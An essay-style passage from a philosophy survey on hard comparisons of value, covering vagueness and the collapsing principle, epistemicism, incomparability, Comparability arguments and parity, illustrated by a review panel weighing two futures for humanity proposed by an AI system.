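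Suppose there is a zone of hard incommensurateness from roughly 950 to 1,050 years, with vague edges, and it is unclear whether the version of B with lives of 1,051 years is still in the zone or already better than A. In either case this version is not worse than A, so it is false that A is better, but it is not false that this version is better than A. By the collapsing principle, this version is therefore better than A, and the edge was not vague after all. The same reasoning applies to any other borderline version. So if there is a hard zone, it must have exact edges, and a single extra day of life could change B from incommensurate with A to better than A. Broome found this unbelievable and concluded that there is no hard zone.

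Erik Carlson doubted the collapsing principle. Suppose Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that clearly counts, but Alf is better at rhetoric, and it is unclear whether rhetoric counts. Beth is definitely not the better philosopher, because Alf at least matches her in everything. But it is unclear whether Alf is better or whether they are equally good. The collapsing principle implies that Alf is better. Broome replied that Carlson assumes the one-sided indefiniteness that the principle excludes, so his example can't be evidence against it. That leaves a stalemate, although most people will find the example more plausible than the principle. Constantinescu proposed restricting the principle to cases in which it is clear which properties count.

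Elson's counterexample in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* doesn't depend on any doubt about what counts. He imagines someone choosing a holiday who prefers large countries to countries that are not large, but doesn't otherwise care about size. Russia is much bigger than the United States, but both are large, so the difference gives him no reason to prefer Russia. Ireland, France and China are equally good destinations apart from their size. China is clearly large, Ireland clearly is not, and France is a borderline case.

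1. Ireland is definitely not better than France, because it could be better only if Ireland were large and France were not.
2. It is unclear whether France is better than Ireland, because it is unclear whether France is large.
3. So, by the collapsing principle, France is better than Ireland.
4. France could be better only by being large. So France is large.
5. France is definitely not better than China, and it is unclear whether China is better than France.
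6. So, by the collapsing principle, China is better than France.
7. China could be better only if France were not large. So France is not large.

The two halves contradict each other, and all we assumed about France was that it is borderline large. So the principle is false if there are any borderline cases, and it has nothing to apply to if there are none.

Line 4 follows from line 3 because France and Ireland are equally good on any sharpening of "large" that excludes France. So if France is better than Ireland on every sharpening, it must be large on every sharpening. This inference depends on the particular preference, since in general a thing can be definitely more F than another without being definitely F. Andorra, for example, is larger than Monaco but is not large.

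In a 2022 chapter, Broome accepts Elson's point that the principle is not true in every case. But he points out that the holiday preference is highly contrived, because all the countries that aren't large are exactly as good as one another, and he knows of no natural property like that. He adds that the example contains no hard incommensurateness, because the only countries that are definitely neither better nor worse than France are definitely equal to it. He therefore still thinks that the principle may hold in ordinary cases and that it is some evidence for his view. However, he no longer has the exceptionless principle he would need to argue that hard incommensurateness is impossible.

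Elson's example doesn't refute a weaker version of the principle. On this version, if y is definitely not better than x, and x is not definitely not better than y, then x is definitely either better than y or equally good. Like the original, it would exclude hard incommensurateness. Broome doesn't use it, because he sees no reason to believe it once the stronger principle has failed.

### Betterness that comes in degrees

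Broome now relies more on a different argument. As lives in B get longer, B gets better, and it also seems to get closer to being better than A. Vagueness explains this even where no version of B is definitely better than A. The version with 1,050-year lives is better than A for weights above 0.75, while the version with 950-year lives is better only for weights above 1.25. The longer version is therefore better than A on every sharpening where the shorter version is, and on some others too. In that sense, it is closer to being better than A.

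In a hard zone, this gradation stops. If the 950-year and 1,050-year versions are both inside the zone, it is definitely false that either is better than A, and definitely false that either is worse. They have exactly the same standing relative to A, although one is clearly better than the other. Broome finds it implausible that B's standing would improve gradually up to the edge of the zone, stay fixed across a hundred-year range, and then start to improve again. He also argues that the degrees help to explain what goes wrong when Sartre's student turns down a fairly safe route to England one day and accepts a more dangerous one the next.

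Broome describes the gradation as inconclusive evidence, because a defender of hard incommensurateness could account for degrees without vagueness. Colours that are definitely red, for example, still differ in how red they are. Chang objects that the argument assumes we can put options in a line along which each is a little better than the last, when small changes may not add up so neatly. Longer lives in B might bring in a new consideration, such as whether leaders ever step down, or might spoil the balance between the other goods. Her objection is fair as a general warning, but a defender of hard incommensurateness needs to show that there is no such line in any of the cases at issue, and in many of them, such as two jobs that differ only in salary, there plainly is one.

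Elson avoids the dispute by arguing that the vagueness view doesn't need the collapsing principle. Everyone accepts that value words are vague. If vagueness already accounts for pairs of options that we cannot rank, those who believe in a further kind of incommensurateness must say what it explains that vagueness doesn't. Elson admits that without the principle, his view has the awkward consequence of treating Alf and Beth as incommensurate, although Beth is definitely not better and nobody would have thought of them as a typical hard comparison.

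### Exact boundaries that nobody can know

Epistemicists, including Timothy Williamson, offer an alternative to supervaluation. They hold that every vague word has an exact boundary. On this view, there is a number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and Herbert is on one side of it or the other. We can't find out which, even if we know all about his hair and are fully competent speakers of English. No research could remove this ignorance, unlike our ignorance of how many children people in B would have.

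On this view, one weight on closeness is correct, but no reviewer or AI system could ever discover it. If the weight is 0.97, for example, A is better than B by 129.7 points to 129.1.

Flanigan and Halstead argued in 2018 that if epistemicism is true, and hard comparisons are borderline cases, then the options in small improvement cases are comparable. This conclusion needs further argument, because an epistemicist could believe in a gap with exact but unknowable edges, inside which the versions of B are neither better nor worse than A. Flanigan and Halstead object that this view fails whether or not some version in the gap is exactly as good as A. If one were, every better version would be better than A and every worse version would be worse than A, so the gap would shrink to a single point. If none were, we could always be confident that two hard-to-compare options are not exactly equally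 good, yet informed people can be unsure whether two artists are equally creative.

They have a further argument, which they also direct against parity. Suppose Elton is just creative enough to count as creative, and Freddie falls just short. If one person is creative and another is not, the first is more creative than the second. So Elton is more creative than Freddie, even though the two are so close, and creative in such different ways, that nobody could know this. The two are therefore neither incomparable nor on a par. Because there are endless pairs like this, the argument would put comparable pairs throughout the supposed zone of parity.

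A believer in parity can reject the step that Flanigan and Halstead rely on. Suppose that a good future is one that is better than some neutral future, and that A is neutral. A+ is then good because it is better than A, while B is not good because it is on a par with A. The step implies that A+ is better than B, which the believer in parity denies. Flanigan and Halstead accept that the step may have exceptions, and mention a theory by Johan Gustafsson on which some lives are "blank", meaning not good, bad or neutral. They think exceptions are rare, but for anyone who already believes in parity, exceptions will be common in the cases that matter.

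The obvious objection to epistemicism is that exact boundaries are hard to believe. Flanigan and Halstead answer that the rival theories have them too. In the example above, versions of B become definitely better than A at exactly 1,100 years, so one extra day of life settles an unclear comparison. That is no easier to believe than a sharp line between bald and not bald. A supervaluationist can say that it's also vague which weights are admissible, a complication Broome leaves out for simplicity, but Flanigan and Halstead doubt that anyone can avoid a sharp boundary somewhere. They are right that the problem is shared, but epistemicists still need to explain what makes 0.97 the correct weight rather than 0.98, when no speaker has ever used "flourishing" in a way that distinguishes between them.

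### Whether a coin toss could settle it

Chang thinks vagueness is the least plausible explanation of hard comparisons. She accepts that value words can be vague, but argues that vague questions and hard comparisons differ in how we can resolve them. She asks us to imagine Jack and Jill, who know all the relevant facts and are sorting people into a "bald" pile and a "not bald" pile, with nothing at stake. When they get to Herbert, a borderline case, they may as well toss a coin. If Jack puts him in one pile and Jill puts him in the other, they don't really disagree. Next they sort pairs of artists by whether the first is more creative than the second, and they reach Mozart and Michelangelo. Chang thinks a coin toss would be out of place here, and that if Jack and Jill put the pair in different piles, they really do disagree and can argue about it.

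Chang argues that hard comparisons cannot be cases of vagueness, because an arbitrary stipulation settles a vague case but not a hard comparison. If Herbert is borderline bald, stipulating that he is bald closes the question. If you stipulate, by flipping a coin, that investment banking is a better career than interior design, how the two careers compare is still an open question. Chang calls what is left unsettled "resolutional remainder". She stresses that it isn't a feeling of unease, since a confident person who never thinks about the choice again has still not settled which career is better.

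Constantinescu suggests that the difference comes from how much the answer matters to us. Suppose Jack and Jill's boss plans to kill everyone in the "bald" pile. Tossing a coin over Herbert would now seem appalling, though "bald" is as vague as before. This explains why people are reluctant to toss a coin over careers or the future of humanity, but it doesn't cover all of Chang's cases. She imagines a schoolteacher deciding which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Very little depends on the answer, but if the teacher simply stipulates that Timmy's is more beautiful than Tommy's, she has not found out whether it is.

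J. Robert G. Williams accepts Chang's description of what such choices are like but denies that it counts against vagueness. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, he argues that the same features turn up in decisions where it is indeterminate what to do but no values conflict. If so, they can't be a sign of some further relation between values.

Elson questions whether Jack and Jill could have the disagreement that Chang describes. Suppose they agree that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and that they are not equally creative. If Jack then puts Mozart in the "more creative" pile because of his creativity, he contradicts himself. Jack and Jill can sensibly argue about whether this is a hard comparison, but once they agree that it is, they have nothing left to argue about.

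Elson also thinks that baldness and creativity differ in too many other ways to make a fair test, and offers a closer pair of cases. Two selectors are filling the last place at a university. One candidate has test scores about 5 percent higher, and the other has done somewhat more volunteering. In one version, the selectors are told to admit the best candidates. In the other, they are told to admit the candidate with the higher scores unless that candidate has done "substantially" fewer hours of volunteering, and the difference in hours is a borderline case of "substantially". The first version involves a hard comparison of value, and the second a plainly vague rule. In both, Elson says, the instructions don't determine who gets the place, and the selectors can only choose arbitrarily.

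His cases are convincing about what to do, but Chang is mainly concerned with what is true. After the selectors toss their coin and give one candidate the place, someone could still ask whether she was the better one.

The most direct reply is that stipulation doesn't settle vague questions either. In a 2024 conference talk, *Vague Disagreements*, Magnell argued that defenders of the vagueness view need not accept that a vague question can always be resolved by stipulation. Zeller argues for this in detail. The person in charge of a ball game's rules can make a ball on the line count as a goal by declaring that it does, but nobody has that authority over the word "bald". If Jack announces that "bald" will mean having fewer than 1,002 hairs and finds that Herbert qualifies, he has only answered a question about his new word. Even after Jack's announcement, Herbert's resemblance to men who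 are not bald is still a reason against calling him bald.

This seems right, and it removes the contrast that Chang's objection depends on. She anticipates a version of the reply and asks what vagueness still explains if sharpening a word never settles the question. It explains why there was no settled answer in the first place, and why the small improvement doesn't produce one. A panel could vote to give closeness a weight of 0.5, and the AI system could then rank A above B and proceed with the plan for A. But nobody would have shown a member who voted for 1.5 that A is the better future.

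## Incomparability: no ranking to be found

If A and B are incomparable, no weight on closeness is the right one, so the member who voted for 1.5 may have been looking for something that does not exist. The covering consideration applies to both futures, but no positive relation of value holds between them. "Better than", "worse than" and "equally good" are positive relations because they describe how two things stand to each other, while "not better than" only rules something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "positive" has no clear definition here, but the idea is easy enough to use.

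Someone who believes in incomparability can accept the table of totals from the discussion of vagueness, in which A beat B at some weights on closeness and lost at others. A supervaluationist concludes from the table that "A is better" is neither true nor false. The believer in incomparability can hold that a future is better only if it wins at every reasonable weight, which makes "A is better" false. For the same reason, "B is better" and "they are equally good" are also false. On this view, if a panel voted for a weight of 0.5 and then reported that A is the better future, its report would be false.

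### Whether "good as a future" applies

The lack of a common unit is a much smaller problem than incomparability, because options can still have a clear order without one. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang treats incomparability as the more significant phenomenon. The panel does not need a unit, since it only has to know which future is better.

Noncomparability occurs when the covering consideration does not apply at all, as tastiness does not apply to the number four. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) propose that a consideration applies to a thing if the thing does at least as well on it as itself. It would be odd to call a song at least as hairy as itself, because hairiness doesn't apply to songs.

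Two things can each pass this test on a different consideration, because one word can cover both. A seminar is at least as long as itself, and so is Fifth Avenue, but the seminar's length is in hours and the avenue's is in miles. Dorr and colleagues suspect that a cup of coffee and the latest Star Wars film are also good in different senses. Perhaps A is good for the people of A, B is good for the people of B, and no single kind of goodness covers both.

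Both A and B are better than a future in which a billion people live in constant pain, and "better" seems to mean the same thing in both comparisons. By contrast, nothing is shorter than both the seminar and Fifth Avenue in a single sense of "short". So "good as a future" probably applies to both A and B.

The word "humanity" is more likely to cause trouble. If the people of B share so much that they no longer count as human beings, B is not a future for humanity. But a reviewer who thought this would probably regard B as close to extinction and rank it below A, and so would still be comparing the two.

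### Many values and no exchange rate

The most obvious argument for incomparability starts from the plurality of values. Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, held that people have many competing goals and that no single scale measures them all. A society can gain equality by giving up some liberty, but Berlin denied that any formula determines how much equality makes up for the lost liberty. The futures offer several such goods, including the number of lives, their length, closeness between people and continuity with the past.

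Plurality of values alone does not imply incomparability, since a person could believe in many values and also in a correct way of weighing them. Dorr and colleagues describe the further steps needed, which they call the "tradeoff argument", though they reject its conclusion. Suppose two things are good in quite different ways. If one were better, or if they were equally good, some particular weighting of those ways would have to explain it. But according to the argument, nothing favours one weighting over the others, so neither thing is better and they are not equally good.

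The argument also works outside moral values, and John Maynard Keynes applied it to probability in 1921. He imagined three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalisation. One set is larger, another varies the irrelevant conditions more carefully, and the third supports a generalisation with a wider scope. Keynes held that the question of which generalisation is most probable has no answer. Derek Parfit made a similar claim about two painful ordeals, one longer and the other more intense. Only pain matters in his example, so the argument can work with a single value, as long as that value has more than one dimension.

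The premise about weightings is hard to deny for A and B, since nothing anyone knows about closeness makes a weight of 1 correct and a weight of 0.8 wrong. But John Broome and other defenders of vagueness accept this too, and they conclude that it is indeterminate which future is better. The tradeoff argument gives no reason to think that an unsettled weighting makes "A is better" false, which incomparability requires.

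Goods of different kinds can sometimes be compared, although some people infer from plurality that they never can. Mozart, for example, was more creative than a hopeless sculptor who has never had an original idea. Chang calls such comparisons "nominal-notable" because one item is a notable example of its kind and the other barely qualifies. Music and sculpture differ just as much when the sculptor is Michelangelo, so that difference alone cannot explain why Mozart and Michelangelo are hard to compare.

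The comparison of futures also has a nominal version, in which only a hundred people are left, who live a thousand years each and share their memories. Almost everyone would say that A is better, so a reviewer can weigh a large number of familiar lives against closeness. In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) goes much further and argues that no two bearers of value are incomparable. Her later chaining argument is meant to get from the easy comparison to the hard one by small steps.

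Without some such bridge, the nominal examples don't settle whether A and B are comparable. On the scoring used for vagueness, the hundred people's future gets 30 points for closeness and practically none for life, so A scores higher at every weight below 6, and the reasonable weights go no higher than 1.5. A believer in incomparability therefore expects A to be clearly better than that future, and expects this clear verdict to disappear as the two futures become more evenly matched.

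Some comparisons don't require weighting the dimensions of value. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend a principle called Strong Pareto, which holds that an option is better overall if it matches or beats its rival on every dimension and beats it on at least one. By this principle, A+ is better than A whatever the panel thinks about closeness, and it would still be better than A if A and B were incomparable.

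Two things can also be comparable even when choosing one means losing something that the other cannot replace. James Griffin thought that people often mistake this irreplaceability for incomparability. Someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one scoop of chocolate may still miss the chocolate. If the panel chose B, its members might mourn private memories for the rest of their lives and still be right that B was better.

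### Refusing to compare

Joseph Raz argued that some things are incomparable because of what it takes to have them. Most people would be insulted if a stranger offered them a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought this was because being someone's companion partly consists in refusing to put a price on companionship, so a person who would consider the offer isn't capable of that sort of relationship. The same applies to a friend who would name a fee for ending the friendship.

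Raz thought that people who choose money over companionship have only chosen another kind of life, which might be fulfilling in its own way. If companionship were worth more than any amount of money, they would all be acting against reason, so Raz did not mean that it is.

Raz's account faces the difficulty that a relationship may require a belief without making it true. A club could require its members to believe that its founder was a genius even if he was not. Chang also objects that the account seems to make incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

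That dependence matters because the panel needs a verdict that does not depend on who is judging. One member may feel that accepting extra years of life in exchange for the loss of private minds would betray humanity, much as taking the stranger's money would betray a spouse. Raz's account explains why she refuses to weigh the two, but a colleague without this loyalty has no such reason to refuse. The reviewers are also judging relationships that other people would have. A woman who would never put a price on her own marriage can still think that a world with many happy marriages is better than one with few.

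Elizabeth Anderson's argument rests on a pragmatic theory of value. She holds that calling something good is roughly saying that it is rational to value it, and that a comparison is neither true nor false if it serves no practical purpose. Strictly speaking, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this makes the comparison indeterminate, whereas incomparability would make it false that either thing is better. She describes three conditions under which we have no good reason to compare the overall value of two goods.

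- The comparison may be pointless. Anderson's example is a complete ranking of all works of art by their aesthetic value, a project she calls "foolish, boring, and stultifying".
- We may want to leave room for moods and whims, as when deciding what to do on a free Sunday afternoon.
- The goods may play such different roles in our deliberation that a direct comparison makes no sense. If you could save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship, you would ask what you owe to your mother and what you owe to your friend. You would not work out which of the two is more valuable.

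Chang replies that we sometimes do need the comparisons Anderson thinks pointless, and that few choices are like the Sunday afternoon example. Both replies seem right for A and B, because the panel has to assess the two plans and we wouldn't want it to do so by mood.

The condition about different roles has more force. A reviewer may feel that she owes something to people alive now, such as a chance to have grandchildren whose lives they would recognise, and she may not think of this as one more good to add to A's total. But she has then changed the question from which future is better to what the panel ought to do, and she could answer "B" to the first and "approve the plan for A" to the second. Chang's own objection is that Anderson wrongly assumes comparable goods must have some value in common.

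On Anderson's theory, comparing the two futures might have had no purpose, and so no true answer, as long as nobody could bring about either. Once an AI system offers plans for both, the comparison has a use. The theory does not imply that an answer then exists, but Anderson's reason for saying that there is none no longer applies.

### The argument from comparative words

The strongest case against incomparability comes from how people use words like "better". Dorr and colleagues defend Comparability, the principle that if a quality applies to two things, one of them has it at least as much as the other. They think this principle, like transitivity, is part of the logic of comparative words in general, and they point out that linguists who study comparatives mostly take it for granted.

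Dorr and colleagues begin with inferences that sound valid. If Taylor's paper is not as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better. If you did not dance as beautifully as your sister, then she danced more beautifully than you. If A and B were incomparable, the corresponding inference would fail, because A would not be as good as B, but B would not be better than A. They find that these inferences still sound valid with invented adjectives, which suggests that the inferences depend on sentence structure.

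An opponent could say that the speaker assumes the papers can be ranked, and that the inference is valid only on that assumption. Dorr and colleagues test this with sentences in which such assumptions normally show up. "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down, he would take it to a special garage" makes a listener think Ryan has a Ferrari. But a teacher can say that Taylor will get an A-minus even if her paper is better than Kyle's, and nobody will object that the papers might have no ranking.

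Another of their arguments about the futures uses Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. Flanigan and Halstead used the same step for Elton and Freddie.

1. A+ and A are one healthy year apart, and suppose that both are incomparable with B.
2. There is nothing special about 120 and 121 years. So in a series of versions of A, each one year shorter than the last, any two neighbours are both incomparable with some version of B.
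3. The versions at the top of the series are good futures and those at the bottom are not. So at some point a good version, G, comes just before a version that is not good, N.
4. By line 2, some version of B is incomparable with both G and N. Call it B*.
5. If B* is good, it is better than N, by Strong Monotonicity. If B* is not good, G is better than B*.
6. Either way, B* is comparable with one of them, which contradicts line 4.

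One reply is to deny line 2 at the boundary between good and not good. The neighbouring versions of A on either side of that boundary would then have no version of B incomparable with both, although every other pair of neighbours would. Dorr and colleagues call this a bottleneck and consider it arbitrary, because the reasons for incomparability are the same at the boundary as elsewhere. The inference also sounds valid with "very good" and "extremely good", so each of these would need its own bottleneck.

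Dorr and colleagues still have to explain why so many people say of two things that neither is better and that they are not equally good. They attribute this to vagueness. When people say that a man with thinning hair is not bald but not *not* bald either, they mean that he is not definitely one or the other, which is no contradiction. Dorr and colleagues read "neither future is better" in the same way. They note that philosophers who argue for incomparability often hedge, saying that we "might claim" that neither thing is better or that there are no precise truths about it.

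They also doubt how much the small improvement argument can show. The head of a hiring committee may say that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be silly to object that, if they were equally good, one more teaching job on the first CV would have made it the better one, yet the small improvement argument attacks equality in this way. Perhaps "equally good" is often only a rough description, which people give up as soon as someone points out a small difference.

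### Replies to the argument

*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) answers the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility that some things are incomparable in value. As in the reply to Flanigan and Halstead, the principle is easiest to doubt if a future that is not good need not be worse than every good one. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* describes options that combine a positive and a negative feature and are not positive, negative or even fairly neutral overall. B could be such an option if closeness counts strongly for it and the loss of privacy counts strongly against it.

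Rejecting the principle is counterintuitive, since "a good career is better than one that isn't good" sounds like a truism. An opponent of the principle might say that it holds in nearly all cases and that we overlook the exceptions. Dorr and colleagues reply that most things we eat are not pecan pies, but nobody thinks that "this is food, so it is not a pecan pie" is a valid inference. So the fact that an inference is usually right does not explain why it seems valid.

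Another reply is that Comparability has consequences too strong to accept. In a companion paper, *Consequences of Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl use the principle to argue that everyone has complete preferences and exact degrees of belief, and that there is almost always one thing a person ought to do. On this view, a reviewer whose evidence leaves B's expected value anywhere from 40 to 60 still has exact probabilities, though she could not say what they are. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl admit that some readers will take these conclusions as reasons to reject the principle. That is reasonable, especially for someone who finds imprecise credence more believable than a rule about English comparatives.

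Critics could accept everything that Dorr and colleagues say about English and introduce a technical word, "better*", that permits gaps. Dorr and colleagues do not object to new words, but they insist that the original question, asked with the ordinary word, remains unanswered. This is correct, but it gives the panel limited help because, by their own account, the ordinary word is vague in just the cases that people call incomparable. Even if they are right about English, the reviewers learn only that A is better, worse or equally good, and may still be unable to say which.

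### Not yet ranked and not rankable

Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of incompleteness in a ranking. Incompleteness is *tentative* when a person has not ranked two options but might do so with more information or thought. It is *assertive* when she claims that the options cannot be ranked. A reviewer who does not yet know how few children B would have is in the tentative position, and she may rank the futures once she finds out. A reviewer convinced by the tradeoff argument takes the assertive position. She would expect the number of births to add another consideration without giving her a way to weigh it.

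Sen's work on inequality shows how an assertive gap can arise. When the several aspects of inequality all agree, one distribution of income is clearly more unequal than another, but when they conflict, there may be no ranking. Sen did not regard this as a defect in the idea of inequality, and he thought a person could still choose sensibly by taking a maximal option, one that no available alternative beats.

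The assertive claim, that A and B cannot be ranked, is much harder to defend than a reviewer's report that she has not ranked them. Her report stays true of her at that time even if the AI system later produces a convincing argument for A, whereas one sound argument for A would refute the assertive claim. To support that claim, a reviewer has to show that no further fact and no better understanding of closeness would favour either future. Berlin's general point about plural values cannot establish this for a particular pair, since the nominal cases involve the same values and have clear answers.

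Sen's distinction does not cover every explanation of a hard comparison. If epistemicism is true, A and B have a ranking that no amount of work would uncover, so it would be wrong to say that they cannot be ranked and misleading to say that nobody has ranked them yet. If Dorr and colleagues are right about "better", the assertive claim that neither future is better and they are not equally good is never true.

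## Parity: comparable options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Suppose, against Dorr and colleagues, that neither A nor B is better and they are not equally good. Most philosophers would conclude that the two futures are incomparable. Chang rejects trichotomy, and she argued in 2002 that many such pairs are comparable because they are on a par.

Parity sounds like a contradiction to anyone who defines "incomparable" as "neither better, worse nor equally good". Chang answers by imagining someone who recognises only the relations "better" and "worse", and who therefore calls two equally good things incomparable. We would say that she has overlooked a relation, not that she merely uses the word differently. So our ordinary idea of comparability doesn't settle which relations there are, and people who recognise only "better", "worse" and "equally good" may have overlooked one too.

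### A difference with a size but no direction

On Chang's account, two things are comparable when there is an evaluative difference between them, even a difference of zero, and incomparable when there is no such difference. Most differences in value have a size and a direction, as when one job is much better than another. When two things are equally good, the difference is zero. In Chang's later account, two things are on a par when the difference between them is greater than zero but favours neither. Distance also has a size without favouring either side. Paris and London are about 340 kilometres apart, whichever city you measure from.

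Parity therefore differs from near-equality. Two novels by the same author in the same style might be almost equally good, and then a modest improvement to one would settle which is better. A and B may differ greatly even though the difference favours neither, which would explain why one extra year in A does not make it better than B.

Parity also differs from equality in chains of comparisons. If two futures are each exactly as good as a third, they are as good as each other. But A is on a par with B, and B with A+, even though A+ is better than A. Chang thinks parity may also occur outside ethics, and suggests that a bicycle is on a par with a plank in bulkiness.

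### The chaining argument

To establish parity, Chang needs to show that A and B are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Her chaining argument is meant to show this. Her own example compares Mozart with a series of sculptors, from a hopeless one up to Michelangelo. For the two futures, the series runs from a version of B with only a hundred people up to B itself.

1. A is not better than B, not worse, and not equally good.
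2. Remove people from B, a hundred at a time, and change nothing else. After 9,999,999 steps, only a hundred people are left.
3. A is better than this last version, so A is comparable with it.
4. Adding a hundred people, with nothing else changed, cannot make two comparable futures incomparable.
5. So A is comparable with the version that has two hundred people. By the same reasoning it is comparable with the version that has three hundred, and so on up to B.
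6. So A and B are comparable. By line 1, the relation between them is not one of the usual three, so there must be a fourth.

The argument depends mainly on line 4, which Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle, or the Difference Principle for short. She finds it very hard to believe that a tiny change in one respect could remove all evaluative difference between two things that previously differed in value. The argument doesn't assume that comparability is transitive. If comparability were transitive, the steps would be unnecessary, because A and B are both comparable with the version that has a hundred people.

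Chang accepts that the principle has exceptions. Suppose we cannot weigh one person's well-being against another's, and call one situation better than another only if somebody gains and nobody loses. A situation where your well-being is 10 and mine is 9 is then incomparable with one where yours is 9 and mine is 10. But if we raise your 9 to 10, the second situation becomes better than the first, so a small change has made an incomparable pair comparable. She therefore limits the principle to cases in which we compare things by balancing one respect against another.

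A long series of small changes can also introduce a new consideration. In Chang's example, the salary of a legal career rises from $82,000 to $515,600, and at some point the lawyer joins the upper class. The chain for B has this problem at its lower end, because a hundred people could all share memories with one another and would be close to extinction. But the chain could stop at ten million people, where neither consideration matters yet. Most reviewers would still judge A better than that version of B, so the argument can start there.

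### Whether the argument is a sorites

The chaining argument resembles a sorites paradox, such as one that starts with £1, adds a pound at a time, and concludes that someone with a million pounds is not rich. Chang acknowledges this, but points out that an argument of this form can be sound. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so a million is a natural number. She also suggests that "comparable" may not be vague, because things are not more or less comparable in the way that people are more or less bald, though she admits this may not be decisive. Her main reply is that hard comparisons cannot be borderline cases, because stipulating an answer does not settle them.

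Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this reply shows at most that A and B are not a borderline case of "better". An opponent can accept that and still hold that A and B are definitely incomparable and that the zone of incomparability has vague edges. On the scoring used for vagueness, A beats any version of B with fewer than 900 million people at every reasonable weight on closeness. So the edge would lie near 900 million, and versions of B close to that size would be borderline comparable with A. Line 4 would then look true at every step, just as "one more pound never makes a person rich" does, but the chain would still fail.

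If the zone has an exact edge instead, line 4 is just the claim that there is no such edge. Anyone who accepts line 4 has then rejected the opponent's view, and the rest of the argument adds nothing. Broome's collapsing principle implies that a zone of incomparability cannot have vague edges, which would have helped Chang here, but Elson's holiday destinations example is a counterexample to the principle.

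Elson does not claim to have refuted parity, or even to have proved that the chaining argument is a fallacy. We know the argument about the pounds goes wrong because a person with a million pounds is obviously rich, but nobody can be as confident that A and B are incomparable. Still, Elson seems right that the chaining argument gives someone who thinks comparability fades out gradually no independent reason to believe that A and B are comparable.

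Martijn Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, objects to the Difference Principle with an example of two careers. The first scores 10 for salary and 5 for working environment, and the second scores 5 for salary and 10 for environment. The chain starts from a bad career that scores 1 for salary and 5 for environment, which is clearly worse than the second career because it scores lower on both. We then raise its salary in small steps. Once its salary score passes 5, the improved career is better than the second on salary but worse on environment, so we have to weigh salary against environment for the first time. A small step has therefore created the problem that people who believe in incomparability think has no solution.

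Chang can avoid this by starting from a comparison that already requires weighing. The version of B with ten million people is ahead of A in closeness and far behind in total years of life, and A still seems better. Boot replies that such verdicts are easy only when one of the advantages is too small to matter. A career that pays a few cents more in a miserable office is worse than one with a pleasant office, but we reach that verdict by ignoring the cents, so it does not show that we could weigh a large pay rise against the office. This reply works less well for the futures, because the closeness of ten million people is hardly trivial. Boot also argues that small steps can lead from a comparison we can settle by reasoning to one we cannot, which is how a defender of incomparability would describe the chain.

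Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, suggests that the Difference Principle may beg the question and that it leaves very little room for incomparability. Chang answers the second objection by restricting the principle to cases where values can balance one another, so incomparability remains possible elsewhere. But the restriction makes the argument less useful for A and B. A reviewer who believes that nothing balances closeness against numbers will say that the principle doesn't apply, and the chain gives her no reason to change her mind.

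### Parity as permissible preference

Wlodek Rabinowicz analyses parity without the chaining argument. He adopts the fitting-attitude analysis of value, which defines "better" as what reason requires us to prefer. On his account, two things are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one. If A and B are on a par, a reviewer who prefers A and a colleague who prefers B may both be reasonable.

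A person who compares A and B can prefer A, prefer B, be indifferent, or have a gap in her preferences. Each of these attitudes is either permissible or not, and at least one must be permissible. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 15 combinations, each of which is a way A and B could be related.

| Permissible attitudes | Combinations | Relation between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Only preferring A | 1 | A is better |
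| Only preferring B | 1 | B is better |
| Only indifference | 1 | Equally good |
| Only a gap | 1 | Incomparable |
| Preferring A and preferring B, with or without the other two | 4 | On a par |
| Preferring A, plus indifference, a gap or both | 3 | No ordinary name |
| Preferring B, plus indifference, a gap or both | 3 | No ordinary name |
| Indifference and a gap | 1 | No ordinary name |

Fifteen is the maximum. If reason never permitted a gap, for example, only seven combinations would be left.

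The analysis works with whole rankings, so it also covers the small improvement. Suppose reason permits a reviewer to rank the futures only as A+, A, B or as B, A+, A. Both rankings put A+ above A, so A+ is better than A. B is above both in one ranking and below both in the other, so it is on a par with each of them. Weights of 0.5 and 1.5 on closeness gave these same two rankings. For a supervaluationist, the weights are different meanings of "flourishing", whereas for Rabinowicz they would be different preferences that a reasonable person may have.

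This makes parity much less mysterious, but perhaps also less distinctive. Joshua Gert, who first explained parity in terms of permissible preferences, used the idea to challenge Chang's claim that parity is a basic relation alongside the other three. Someone who believes in incomparability could also accept most of the analysis, since Raz already thought that reason permits either choice when options are incomparable. In the table, reason permits a preference between options on a par but requires a preference gap between incomparable ones, and a person who finds A and B hard to compare will often not know which applies.

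Gert's own model gives each option a range of strengths with which a person may reasonably want it. One option is better than another if its whole range lies above the other's, and when the ranges overlap, neither is better. The model runs into difficulty if we add a fourth future, B+, which is B with one more healthy year for everyone, and suppose that each version of A is on a par with each version of B.

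1. A+ is better than A, so the bottom of A+'s range is above the top of A's.
2. A is on a par with B+, so their ranges overlap, and the top of A's range is at least as high as the bottom of B+'s.
3. B+ is better than B, so the bottom of B+'s range is above the top of B's.
4. B is on a par with A+, so the top of B's range is at least as high as the bottom of A+'s.
5. Together, these imply that the bottom of A+'s range is above itself, which is impossible.

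So ranges cannot represent these four futures, although nothing about the futures is odd. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues more generally that parity is incompatible with any representation of value by intervals. Rabinowicz's rankings can represent the four futures, because one permissible ranking can put both versions of A on top and another can put both versions of B on top.

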